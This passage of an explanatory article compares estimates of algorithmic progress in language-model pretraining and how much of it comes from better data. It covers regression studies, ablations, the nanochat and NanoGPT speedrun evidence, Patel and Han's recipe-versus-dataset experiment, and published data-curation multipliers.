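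The main analysis left out models known to be distilled. The team wanted to relate capability to the compute used in a model's own training run, and distilled models also benefit from the compute used to train their teachers. The exclusion is reasonable for that purpose, but it removes one way that better data can save compute. It is also incomplete, because developers often don't reveal whether they used distillation.

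In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that the exclusion is unprincipled when the goal is to measure how quickly other developers can catch up. He expects developers to use existing models by default to help train new ones, so he counts the resulting savings as part of catching up. This argument doesn't apply to progress at the frontier, where no stronger model exists yet to learn from.

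Scher used a simpler method. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes an index that averages ten benchmarks. For every fifth point on this index, Scher found the first model to reach that score, then each later model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. A line through those models shows how fast the compute requirement fell. For models from 2023 to 2025, the median rate of decline was 16× a year and a weighted average was 57×.

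The estimated rate varies enormously between lines: it was about 2× a year at an index score of 50 and about 30,000× at 45. The line at 45 starts with xAI's Grok 3, but Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with much less estimated compute. Scher points out that algorithms did not improve by an order of magnitude in that week. Errors in compute estimates also tend to exaggerate the trend, because the method selects the model with the lowest estimate.

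A commenter argued that the result depended on two models with unusually high compute, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B. Scher removed both, and the weighted average fell only to 44×, while the median stayed at 16×. The commenter accepted that the original objection was wrong but raised others that are harder to dismiss. Developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks, and reasoning models use extra computation when they answer, which doesn't count as training compute. After considering other evidence, Scher estimates catch-up progress at 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

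### When better labs make different choices

The formula that Ho and colleagues used in 2024 treats the state of the art as a function of the date, so it assumes that two labs training models in the same month have equally good algorithms and data. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows how this can bias the estimated rate of progress, because labs choose how much data and compute to use partly based on how good their methods are.

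If the labs with the best methods also train on the most text, their models have lower loss for both reasons. Because the table records only the amount of text, the fitted exponent β is then too large and overstates the value of extra tokens. The estimated rate of progress in data efficiency is the time trend in the loss divided by β, so it comes out too low.

The bias can also go the other way. A lab with excellent methods may be able to release the leading model with less text than its rivals. If labs with better methods tend to use less data, the estimate of β will be too small and the estimated rate too high. Whitfill doesn't claim to know which case is more common.

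To see how large the bias could be, Whitfill ran simulations with the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The regression gave 16.5% a year when the correlation between hidden quality and dataset size was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These figures depend on how much labs differ in quality, which Whitfill had to assume.

Whitfill also found a possible sign that the real estimates are too high. In experiments that keep the algorithms fixed, β is about 0.37, whereas the 2024 study estimated about 0.04. If selection explained the entire difference, the estimated rate of progress would be about nine times too high. Applying that correction to the whole growth rate would reduce it from 3× a year to about 1.13×.

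Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and there is another plausible explanation. The experimental exponent describes only the part of the loss that more data can remove. Ho and colleagues usually set the irreducible loss E to zero, so their exponent describes the total loss, which falls much more slowly in percentage terms. If the removable part were a tenth of the total, an exponent of 0.37 would look like 0.037. The time trend would shrink in the same proportion, so the estimated rate of progress would stay about the same. Ho and colleagues also tried including E and found similar exponents, but this was a weak check because their fit put E close to zero for the main Wikipedia test.

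Selection bias is still possible even if the ninefold figure is wrong. The quality of the datasets is also hidden. A lab that collects more text may employ more people to clean it, and some of the benefit of cleaning would then look like a benefit of quantity.

### The range of estimates and the limit on data

The estimates differ in what they measure as well as in their results.

| Estimate | Measure of performance | Efficiency gain per year | Uncertainty |
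|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu | ImageNet accuracy | 2.5× | 1.4× to 10× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss on three text collections | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025 | Capability across 38 benchmarks | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Scher, 2025 | Index of ten benchmarks | 20× | 2× to 200× |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Judgment based on several studies | 10× | 2× to 50× |

The last row is Anson Ho's best guess, with an 80% interval. It includes post-training, which the 2024 study left out, so a higher number is partly to be expected. Ho also considered a comparison between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, a much later OpenAI model trained with about the same compute. The newer model's higher score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, implies a gain of 2× to 5× a year. Ho calls the evidence as a whole shoddy, but thinks it unlikely that several methods would all point to rapid progress by chance.

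Ho also uses the estimated rate to argue that data has been important. At 10× a year, efficiency would have improved about a millionfold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. That seems far too much for changes in architecture and training algorithms to explain. Ho concludes that better data probably supplied much of the gain, along with a few innovations whose advantage grows with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer.

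This argument depends heavily on the total. At 3× a year, six years of progress would come to about 700×, which would leave much less to attribute to data. Ho isn't sure the numbers add up either way, because studies that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still find rapid progress.

These regressions can provide an upper limit on the contribution of better data. If datasets and recipes together improved efficiency by 3× a year, and new recipes did not make models worse, better data cannot have contributed more than 3× a year. Patel and Han's figure of 12× over six years, or about 1.5× a year, is well below that limit, but so is no contribution at all. If the total was 10× a year, the limit is too high to rule out much.

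Even this limit applies only to the models and tests in the table. It doesn't cover savings from distillation if the researchers removed distilled models, or improvements in mathematics if they measured only the prediction of Wikipedia text. A more precise estimate of the total gain would tighten the limit but wouldn't show how much of the gain came from data. To find that out, researchers would need a measure of each dataset's quality, and the most direct way to get one is to train models on the datasets and compare the results.

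## Adding up the known innovations

Some researchers estimate a compute multiplier for each innovation they know about, then see how much of the total from a regression is left over, since the regression doesn't break that total down by cause. The remainder might be the contribution of better data. Gundlach and colleagues did this for 2012 to 2023 and have since revised their totals. The figures below come from the latest version unless otherwise noted.

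### Changing one part at a time

The first experiments used a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters. The team replaced one modern component at a time with an older equivalent, retrained the model, and compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

Most components had little effect. A newer activation function (the formula that sets how strongly each unit in the network responds) multiplied efficiency by 1.17. A newer way of encoding each token's position in the text multiplied it by 1.44, and replacing an older optimizer with the now standard one multiplied it by 1.67. Different schedules for shrinking the training steps changed efficiency by less than 5%. The biggest gain, 1.87×, came from rescaling the network's internal numbers before each layer's main computation instead of after it.

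The team then reverted four components at once. The separate multipliers implied a 3.55× loss of efficiency, but the fitted curves for the old and new packages differed by only 1.33×, so testing parts one by one exaggerates how much each contributed. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T. The 1.33× figure is uncertain, since comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves gives 2.7×.

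Everything they tested, including the switch to the transformer, came to less than 10× at this scale. The regression by Ho and colleagues implied 22,000×.

### Two changes that grew with scale

Before the transformer, the leading language models were LSTMs, networks that read one token at a time and carry forward a running summary. A transformer can look back at earlier tokens directly. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds at a range of sizes, with transformers of up to 29 million parameters, and fitted the best losses at each compute budget C with

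L − 1.9 = A / C^α

where 1.9 is their estimate of the irreducible loss. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. For a transformer with the older components it was 0.089, so the later improvements barely changed the slope.

The difference between 0.093 and 0.067 makes the transformer's advantage grow with compute. To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The transformer's compute multiplier therefore grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4× for every tenfold increase in C. In the paper's first version, the multiplier grew from 6× at a loss of 5.3 to 26× at a loss of 4.4, and the refitted curves imply a similar increase.

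The other scale-dependent change was a correction to how developers divided their compute between model size and training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published scaling laws that favoured bigger models over more text. With ten times more compute, a developer following them would make the model 5.4 times larger but use only 1.9 times more text. The Chinchilla work later found that the two should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this correction using the Chinchilla scaling law, without training any models. Their formula gives a gain of only about 1.1× at 10¹⁸ FLOP, but about 7× at 10²³.

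Combining all this and extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2023 gives the following account.

| Change | Gain by 2023 | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with Kaplan's split of compute | 352× | Extrapolation from small models |
| Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | Calculation from a scaling law |
| Everything else on the list | About 2.6× | Small experiments and published estimates |
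| Total | 3,360× | |
| Regression estimate | 22,000× | |
| Gap | 6.5× | |

"Everything else" includes a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the reconstructed total. A developer who kept training small models would have seen only a small part of this progress.

The 3.7× gain relies on the original Chinchilla constants, which Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected. The corrected constants give about 2.4×. The total would stay the same, because the team calculated the 352× in the first row by dividing the transformer's overall advantage by the Chinchilla gain. A smaller Chinchilla gain would therefore make the first row larger.

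The extrapolation is a bigger worry. Anson Ho, who led the regression study, points out in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, while the first version of the paper drew conclusions about 10²³ FLOP. The advantage might not keep growing in the same way between those scales.

Gundlach and colleagues tested how much this matters by changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction while holding the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. The total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. They also acknowledge that LSTMs might scale better with better settings, since few people have studied how to train large ones. To make the comparison fairer, they removed dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training, which lowered one model's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. They also tried two-layer LSTMs,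 which did worse than single-layer ones.

### Is the gap the contribution of data?

If better data supplied the entire 6.5×, it would account for 19% of the regression's total on a log scale. In the first version of the paper, the total was 6,930× and the gap was 3.2×, so data's share would have been 12%. The implied share rose by more than half between versions, without anyone training a model on a different dataset.

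The gap is the regression's 22,000× divided by the combined gain from the known innovations, and both numbers are very uncertain. At the low end of the sensitivity range, the gap would be about 45×. At the high end, there would be no gap, because the known innovations would add up to more than 22,000×.

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same collection of web text, C4, so their experiments couldn't measure the effect of a better dataset. For data, they used a figure of up to 3× from the literature. In DataComp-LM, a large comparison of training sets, most common web datasets were within 3× of each other in efficiency, although the study claimed about 10× for its own dataset. Other innovations besides data could also explain the gap, including better tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) and many smaller inventions.

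Even a precise estimate of the gap would miss much of what better data does, because the experiments and the regression both measured loss. Neither total includes new abilities that hardly change how well a model predicts ordinary text. Better data's contribution to useful abilities could therefore be larger than the whole gap, and its contribution to loss could be much smaller than the gap.

A coauthor of the paper has publicly rejected the inference, saying the team does not claim that data must make up the remainder, or that the remainder explains capability improvements more broadly.

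Some evidence also suggests that the list is missing innovations unrelated to data. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach examined the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Everyone uses the same text, so better data can't explain the improvement. The contest began in 2024, but its starting point resembles GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, so Gundlach spread the roughly 30× gain over seven years, which gives about 1.6× a year.

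At that average rate, efficiency would have improved 6.77× between 2019 and 2023. The innovations in the earlier paper would give only 2.85× for models of this size over the same years. Gundlach suspects that some speedrun tricks work only for small models or for this contest, but thinks the paper probably missed some innovations. If it missed a factor of two, the gap would shrink from 6.5× to about 3×, before accounting for data.

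Ho argues in the Epoch AI essay, written in February 2026, that better data and scale dependence both play an important role. Models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Scale dependence can't easily explain this, because scale-dependent innovations need bigger training runs to deliver bigger gains. Ho thinks better data is a more likely explanation, although new training methods might also have contributed.

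### Byrnes's wider account

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) tried to cover the whole field, including what Gundlach and colleagues left out. Byrnes has never trained a language model and wrote the piece quickly, hoping for corrections, so its numbers are mostly informed guesses.

Besides the transformer itself, Byrnes estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm have probably contributed less than 10× since 2018, not counting the Chinchilla correction. This includes perhaps 3× for mixture-of-experts, less than 1.5× for the smaller components that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and 2× for tricks they didn't test. Methods that let models handle long documents are in a separate category because Byrnes considers them very important but couldn't find a way to measure their effect as a multiplier. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments would have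 missed most of that effect because their models processed only 128 tokens at a time.

The next category is engineering work that makes better use of chips. Byrnes thinks this can save a lot of money compared with a careless first attempt, but it can't drive exponential progress for long because no chip can be more than 100% busy. Another category is data, which includes expert-written examples, synthetic data, distillation and filtering. Byrnes is almost certain that these improve the best models, since companies spend billions of dollars a year on expert data, but he gives no general estimate of the compute they save. The last category, which includes reinforcement learning and the ability to process images, changes what models can do in ways that Byrnes doesn't think efficiency captures well.

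This account is hard to reconcile with a well-known estimate from Dario Amodei. In the same 2025 essay where he described compute multipliers, Amodei guessed that algorithmic progress was now about 4× a year. He cited his team's 2020 estimate of 1.68× a year, which left out hardware and gains in running models efficiently. Seven years at 4× would be about 16,000×. Some readers objected that Amodei was describing only the current rate. Byrnes accepts that progress may have been slower before, but thinks Amodei's description still implies at least 3,000× over seven years, which seems far too much.

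Byrnes suspects double counting. Suppose a company's chips use 60% of their capacity for useful arithmetic. The company buys more chips, communication between them becomes a bottleneck, and the figure drops to 40%. Its engineers then get it back to 60%. They might call this a 1.5× compute multiplier, but an outsider would see more chips at the same utilisation and would already have counted the gain as growth in compute.

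It's also unclear whether Amodei's 4× includes data. He mentions architecture changes and more efficient use of hardware, and Byrnes thinks the figure excludes better data, but one commenter had assumed it obviously included data. Amodei has seen far more unpublished evidence than his critics, but without a breakdown we can't work out data's share from his estimate.

Another commenter, who drafted much of the reply with Anthropic's model Claude, disputed the engineering figures. The first version of Byrnes's essay had allowed up to 20× for this category. The commenter listed reported utilisation in training runs from 2019 to 2025, which ranged from 30% to 55%, a difference of less than 2×. Byrnes rewrote the section in response, keeping 20× only as a possible gain over a slapdash early implementation on the same hardware and accepting that utilisation has changed little from year to year.

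The same commenter pointed out that Gopher, from 2021, needed roughly a tenth as much compute as two 2023 model families, Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, to reach the same score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages. The commenter offered this as evidence of hidden algorithmic skill at DeepMind. Byrnes replied that the training data could explain the gap equally well, because Gopher's included about 20 times as much text from books. Nobody in the exchange could separate the two explanations, since the models differ in both respects.

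### What nanochat can and can't settle

Byrnes checked the whole account against nanochat, a small open-source project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. In Karpathy's *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* (2026), a model trained in about three hours for $73 scored higher than GPT-2 on CORE, a combination of 22 benchmarks. Training GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000, roughly 600 times as much. Karpathy credits better hardware, software, algorithms and data but doesn't estimate how much each contributed, while Byrnes suggested one possible breakdown.

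| Source of the saving | Byrnes's figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | Trend of 30% a year in computation per dollar |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× | Guess |
| Better use of the hardware | 2.5× | Guess |
| Better data | 8× | Guess |

The four figures multiply to 600, but Byrnes chose them knowing what their product should be. Giving 10× to algorithms and 4× to data would work equally well. Byrnes favours data because GPT-2 trained on pages that Reddit users had linked to, whereas nanochat trained on FineWeb-Edu, a much more carefully filtered collection of educational web pages. The benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning, so educational text should help.

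Comparing compute instead of cost excludes the effect of hardware. The log in nanochat's *Leaderboard* records about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for the $73 model. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and a dataset of around 11 billion tokens, but OpenAI never said how many passes it made over the data. Gundlach assumes 10, and other estimates are 20 or more. With 10 to 20 passes, the formula 6ND puts GPT-2's training compute at 22 to 44 times nanochat's. Byrnes's figures for algorithms and data multiply to 40×, near the top of that range. If algorithms contributed 5×, data contributed between 4× and 9×.

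Some of that would come from using data better rather than from better text. Gundlach guesses that improved text quality alone was worth 2× to 4× since GPT-2, and that larger datasets, fewer repeats and a better balance between text and model size bring the total to around 10×. These guesses are based partly on HellaSwag scores, and FineWeb-Edu may simply suit that test.

Nanochat does provide one direct measurement of the effect of changing the dataset. In March 2026 Karpathy replaced FineWeb-Edu with ClimbMix, a dataset from Nvidia, and the time needed to match GPT-2 fell from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, a 1.37× speedup. The new model also had 24 layers instead of 26 and trained on more tokens per parameter, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of the dataset. The test was also noisy. Three of seven runs with the same settings fell short of GPT-2's score, although the average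 was just above it.

From January to March, the record fell from 3.04 to 1.80 hours. The switch from FineWeb-Edu to ClimbMix accounted for about 60% of that improvement on a log scale, and the rest came from changes to the training recipe, including some that an automated research program found. But Karpathy had earlier tried replacing FineWeb-Edu with FineWeb, DCLM and Olmo data, and each time the results got worse.

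## Retraining old and new recipes on old and new datasets

The most direct test available is to change either the dataset or the recipe while keeping the other fixed, and measure how much compute the new model needs to match the old one. Karpathy's switch from FineWeb-Edu to ClimbMix was a small version of this. Millidge had proposed this kind of test in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, and in September 2026 Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host, and Jerry Han published one with a recipe and a dataset for every year from 2019 to 2025.

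### How the experiment worked

The oldest recipe was GPT-2's and the newest was from OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. In the years between, developers adopted better optimizers, new ways of encoding each token's position, different activation functions and more carefully chosen starting values for the parameters. The oldest dataset was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest was UltraFineWeb, which was filtered from much larger web crawls using a classifier trained to pick out the text most likely to improve a model.

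Patel and Han combined seven recipes with seven datasets and trained one model for each of the 49 pairs, using 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. To see how scores rise with compute, they also trained models at five budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, with at least three random starting points each.

These budgets are tiny. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10¹⁹ FLOP is enough to train a model with about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens of text. GPT-2 used roughly 100 times as much compute, assuming OpenAI made ten passes over its data, and Chinchilla used about 59,000 times as much.

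At each budget, Patel and Han tried several model sizes and kept the one with the lowest loss on held-out text from its training dataset. Loss isn't a fair way to rank models trained on different datasets, so they compared those models on OLMES, a set of ten mostly multiple-choice benchmarks.

Every model used GPT-2's tokenizer, read up to 2,048 tokens at a time and processed 262,144 tokens between parameter updates. The learning rate, which controls the size of those updates, needed more care because a good recipe can perform badly at the wrong rate. Patel and Han searched for the best rate at five combinations of model size and tokens per parameter, then fitted a formula to predict it for other combinations. For OLMo-2, they used the rates its developers recommend for small models.

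They could then read the compute multipliers off the curves of score against compute. Suppose a model trained on the 2019 dataset reaches a certain score with 10¹⁹ FLOP. If a model trained on the 2025 dataset needs only 8.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to reach the same score, the multiplier is 12.

### Twelvefold from data, less than fourfold from recipes

The largest budget gave these results:

| What changed | Gain per year | Range (one standard deviation) | Gain over six years |
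|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 1.51× | 1.45× to 1.57× | 12× |
| Recipe | 1.24× | 1.19× to 1.29× | 3.7× |
| Both | 1.57× | 1.49× to 1.65× | 15× |

Data's 66% share, measured on a log scale, changes only to 59% or 72% if we combine the low end of one range with the high end of the other.

However, these ranges don't include all the error from imperfect tuning, and Patel and Han think the recipe estimates are less certain than they appear. They tuned only the learning rate and gave every recipe the same batch size. The 3.7× estimate is too high if those choices suited the newer recipes better, and too low if they suited the older ones better.

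The modest gain from recipes fits with the 1.33× to 2.7× gain that Gundlach and colleagues found for four improvements to the transformer. They measured loss on a single dataset, so a poor choice of benchmarks can't explain their small gain.

Neither recipes nor datasets improved steadily. The recipe for GPT-NeoX, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, beat GPT-2's recipe at the four smaller budgets but did worse at the largest. Patel and Han suspect noise in the benchmarks, because the NeoX recipe still had the lower loss on held-out text from FineWeb-Edu. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that loss is a good guide to performance among models trained on the same data, which supports this explanation.

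The Pile's low scores are less likely to be an accident, because its makers aimed for variety more than strict filtering. Patel and Han expect the Pile to overtake OpenWebText in larger runs because it contains far more text. They also had trouble keeping training stable when they combined the Pile with GPT-3's recipe. The Pile and NeoX both scored below their 2019 counterparts at the largest budget, so estimating their multipliers meant extending the curves beyond the tested compute.

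The result depends heavily on the starting dataset. A study that began with the Pile instead of OpenWebText would have found a gain of more than 12× from data, over fewer years.

### Why the two gains don't multiply

The joint gain is 15×, well short of the 44× that the separate gains would give if they multiplied. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the shortfall, which would be about 2.3 standard deviations if the errors in the three yearly rates were independent.

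Yet Patel and Han describe the gains as mostly independent. They base this on the 49 scores at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, to which they fitted a simple formula:

score = average + recipe effect + dataset effect

The formula adds a fixed number of points for each recipe, whatever the dataset, and a fixed number for each dataset, whatever the recipe. It explained 88% of the variance in the scores (R² = 0.88). A formula this flexible would explain about 25% of the variance in random scores, but 88% is still a good fit. The other 12% includes real interactions between recipes and datasets, as well as noise from training each pair only once.

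But gains that add in points don't necessarily multiply in compute. They would if every tenfold increase in compute added the same number of points. An invented example shows what can happen when it doesn't.

Suppose the 2019 pair's score rises by 8 points from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP, but by only 4 from 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹. Suppose also that, at every budget, the new dataset adds 4 points with either recipe and the new recipe adds 2 with either dataset, so the formula fits perfectly.

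- With the new dataset alone, a developer can give up 4 points' worth of compute and still match the 2019 pair's score at 10¹⁹ FLOP. That means going back to 10¹⁸ FLOP, which saves 10×.
- With the new recipe alone, the developer can give up 2 points, which is half of that tenfold step and saves about 3.2×.
- With both, the developer can give up 6 points. The first 4 lead back to 10¹⁸ FLOP. Below that, each reduction in compute costs more points, so the last 2 points save only another 1.8×. The total saving is about 18×, not 32×.

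Patel and Han's shortfall could have arisen in the same way, without any conflict between the new recipes and the new data. If the curve bent the other way, as it might near chance scores, the combined saving would be larger than the product. A good fit in points is therefore weak evidence about the combined saving in compute, and the direct figure of 15× is better evidence. The 49 scores also come from a single budget, so we can't tell from them whether recipes and datasets would interact more in larger models.

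Experiments by Mayilvahanan and colleagues help explain why the two might be independent. They trained a transformer and a Mamba model, each with about 420 million parameters, on three datasets, and also included other developers' published models. The curve relating a model's held-out loss to its loss on test answers depended far more on the training data than on the architecture. Optimizer settings also had little effect on the curve, but even removing duplicates from the Pile shifted it slightly.

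This suggests that a better recipe mainly moves a model further along the curve for the same compute, while the dataset determines which curve the model follows. A recipe that lowers loss on one dataset should then be useful on another, as long as it lowers loss there too. But the team related one loss to another and didn't measure the compute needed to reach either, so the results don't give a multiplier for data or recipes. The team also didn't have the budget to train every combination. One group of published models didn't fit the expected curve, perhaps because those models used the same parameters for reading tokens and for predicting them. If so, some details of the recipe do affect the curve.

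### Including the growth of compute

Patel and Han compared data only with recipes. Over the same period, developers also used much more compute, and Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that it grew 4.1× a year for notable models. Suppose that the gains Patel and Han measured in tiny models also apply to large ones, and that all three factors multiply. The total then divides as follows:

| Source | Growth per year | Natural logarithm | Share of total |
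|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.1× | 1.41 | 69% |
| Better data | 1.51× | 0.41 | 20% |
| Better recipes | 1.24× | 0.22 | 11% |

So data can supply most of the efficiency gain but still only about a fifth of overall progress in pretraining. That share doesn't depend much on the growth rate of compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives 5× a year for frontier language models, which would lower data's share to 18%. Using the joint rate of 1.57× instead of the two separate gains, and splitting it by Shapley value, gives 17% with the original compute figure.

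The definition of data makes a much bigger difference to its share. Developers who follow Chinchilla's rule split extra compute equally, in logarithmic terms, between larger models and more text, so half of the 69% would come from training on more tokens. Counting the quantity of text as well as its quality would put data's share at about 55%.

These percentages are only an illustration. Patel and Han's largest run used less compute than GPT-2, so it is a big assumption that their multipliers hold for frontier models. They suspect that careful filtering helps small models more, because a small model has less capacity to waste on poor text.

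### Recipes that make large runs possible

Patel and Han also warn against concluding that work on models mattered less than work on data. They think better recipes may have helped mainly by making large training runs possible. A compute multiplier measured in small runs would not reflect this benefit.

In *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (2026), Millidge argues that the main purpose of architecture research is to remove whatever would stop a model from getting bigger. Many people see it instead as a search for small changes that lower the loss at a fixed size. One of Millidge's examples is QK-norm, a technique that OLMo-2 uses.

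A transformer weights earlier tokens by comparing a list of numbers for the current token (the query) with a list for each earlier token (the key). Each comparison produces a score, and the model converts the scores into weights using exponentials, so a token whose score is 10 higher than another's gets about 22,000 times as much weight. To concentrate on the most useful tokens, the model learns larger queries and keys, which spreads the scores further apart. Larger models also add up more terms in each comparison, so their scores vary more. Eventually the numbers become too extreme for low-precision arithmetic, and the loss can suddenly jump. QK-norm prevents this by rescaling the queries and keys before comparing them. According to Millidge, it has little effect on loss in small models but is vital for stable training in large ones.

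At 10¹⁹ FLOP, QK-norm's compute multiplier might be close to 1. In a run so large that the old recipe always failed, the multiplier would have no finite value, because extra compute wouldn't let the old recipe catch up. Most cases probably fall between these extremes. Millidge suspects that bottlenecks begin as small inefficiencies and compound as models grow. If so, small experiments should detect some of the benefit but greatly underestimate it.

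Other innovations save resources that training compute doesn't measure:

- Mixture-of-experts designs let a model store far more information for the same amount of computation per token. Millidge puts the largest models of this kind at around 10 trillion parameters, compared with hundreds of billions for the largest models that use every parameter each time.
- Grouped-query attention, part of Llama 3's recipe, reduces how much memory a model has to read for each new token it writes. Millidge credits this and related methods with extending the text a model can handle from thousands of tokens to hundreds of thousands. Patel and Han's models never read more than 2,048 tokens at once.
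- FlashAttention reorganises the calculation so that it takes less time and energy. Gundlach and colleagues point out that it leaves the number of operations unchanged, so it can't show up as a saving in FLOP.

It is hard to prove that an innovation was necessary, however, since an old method may look incapable of scaling because nobody has found the right settings for it. In *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), Millidge argues that large-scale training became practical only with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each parameter, after other methods, including the simpler stochastic gradient descent, had failed. Gundlach and colleagues likewise found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer with stochastic gradient descent once each batch held more than 128 examples. But they also cite later work in which the right settings almost closed the gap between stochastic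 gradient descent and Adam.

Better datasets also make large runs possible because they contain more text. At 20 tokens per parameter, one pass through OpenWebText's 9 billion tokens is enough to train a model with 450 million parameters, which takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, just above Patel and Han's largest budget. Training Chinchilla on OpenWebText would have required repeating the text more than 150 times. The experiment therefore stopped shortly before the size of the newer datasets would have started to matter, and it probably underestimates this benefit of data for the same reason that it underestimates QK-norm.

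### The choice of recipes and datasets

Using one recipe per year measures progress in typical public practice, which may lag behind the best methods available. The NanoGPT speedrun gives some idea of what is possible. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. These records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

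This is much more than 3.7× in six years, but the speedrun counts minutes, so its gain includes better use of the chips, and some of its tricks may not work elsewhere. Still, some of the improvements must have reduced the amount of computation needed, and a recipe that included them might have scored better in Patel and Han's experiment. If the gain from recipes had been 10×, data's share would have fallen from 66% to 52%.

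Patel and Han's joint rate of 1.57× a year is also well below the 3× that Ho and colleagues estimated from historical models. Patel and Han suggest that their rate is lower because their runs were too small to benefit from many scale-dependent innovations, the shared tokenizer ruled out gains from better tokenizers, and they measured benchmark scores instead of perplexity. If 3× is the correct total and data contributes 1.51× even in large runs, data accounts for about 38% of progress on a log scale, and is no longer the larger part even though its measured gain is the same.

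The experiment also left out synthetic data, expert-written examples and new sources of high-quality text. Most of the datasets are selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, so the 12× mostly reflects better ways of extracting and filtering text that was already available. Patel and Han note that very different datasets would probably have done well on coding or problem-solving benchmarks. The Pile, which includes scientific papers and computer code, might have done better on those.

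## Why reported gains from curation differ so much

Patel and Han's 12× is one of many published compute multipliers for better data. Others range from below 1×, where curation made the model worse, to over 100×. Some datasets are much better than others, but a lot of this spread comes from what researchers chose to compare and how they converted the results into compute.

### Four reports and their baselines

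*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a testbed for comparing datasets under a fixed training recipe. It started with 240 trillion tokens of raw web text and reported 416 experiments. Its best dataset, DCLM-Baseline, consists of the top 10% of cleaned pages, as ranked by a simple classifier trained to recognise text like answered instructions and popular Reddit explanations.

In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), Apple researchers selected web pages similar to benchmark questions. In *BeyondWeb* (2025), DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, used small language models to rewrite web pages in other formats. The largest reported gains come from *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), in which Magic, a startup building coding models, compared its own recipe with the best open ones.

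| New data or recipe | Compared with | Scale of the runs (FLOP) | Test | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Baseline, plus code and maths | Meta's Llama 3 8B | 1.1 × 10²³ | 53 language tasks | 6.6× |
| DCLM-Baseline | Meta's Llama 2 7B | 1.1 × 10²² | MMLU | 7×, with a higher score |
| Pages similar to benchmarks | The same pool, unselected | 10¹⁹ to 10²² | Ten benchmarks | 4.7× |
| Pages similar to benchmarks | DCLM-Baseline | 10¹⁹ to 10²² | Ten benchmarks | 1.8× |
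| BeyondWeb | RedPajama, a lightly curated web dataset | Up to 8.6 × 10²¹ | 14 benchmarks | 7.7× |
| BeyondWeb | Nvidia's best rewritten web text | Up to 8.6 × 10²¹ | 14 benchmarks | 2.7× |
| Magic's whole recipe | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 10²¹ to 10²⁴ | Loss on mathematics papers | 21× |
| Magic's whole recipe | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 10²¹ to 10²⁴ | Loss on computer science papers | 120× |

Only the Apple and DatologyAI rows compare datasets under the same recipe. The others compare finished models from different companies, so they mix the effect of data with everything else the companies did differently.

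The Llama 3 comparison shows how much this can matter. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter. Overtraining on this scale uses a lot of compute for a small improvement. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, a compute-optimal run could have reached the same predicted loss with about 5.5× less compute. The DCLM model was less overtrained, and the same calculation gives 2.1× for it. A factor of about 2.6 in the 6.6× gap therefore comes from Meta's decision to overtrain more heavily, which leaves roughly 2.5× for better data and any other differences. That is a slight overestimate, because the DCLM model scored a little below Llama 3 on all three of the paper's measures.

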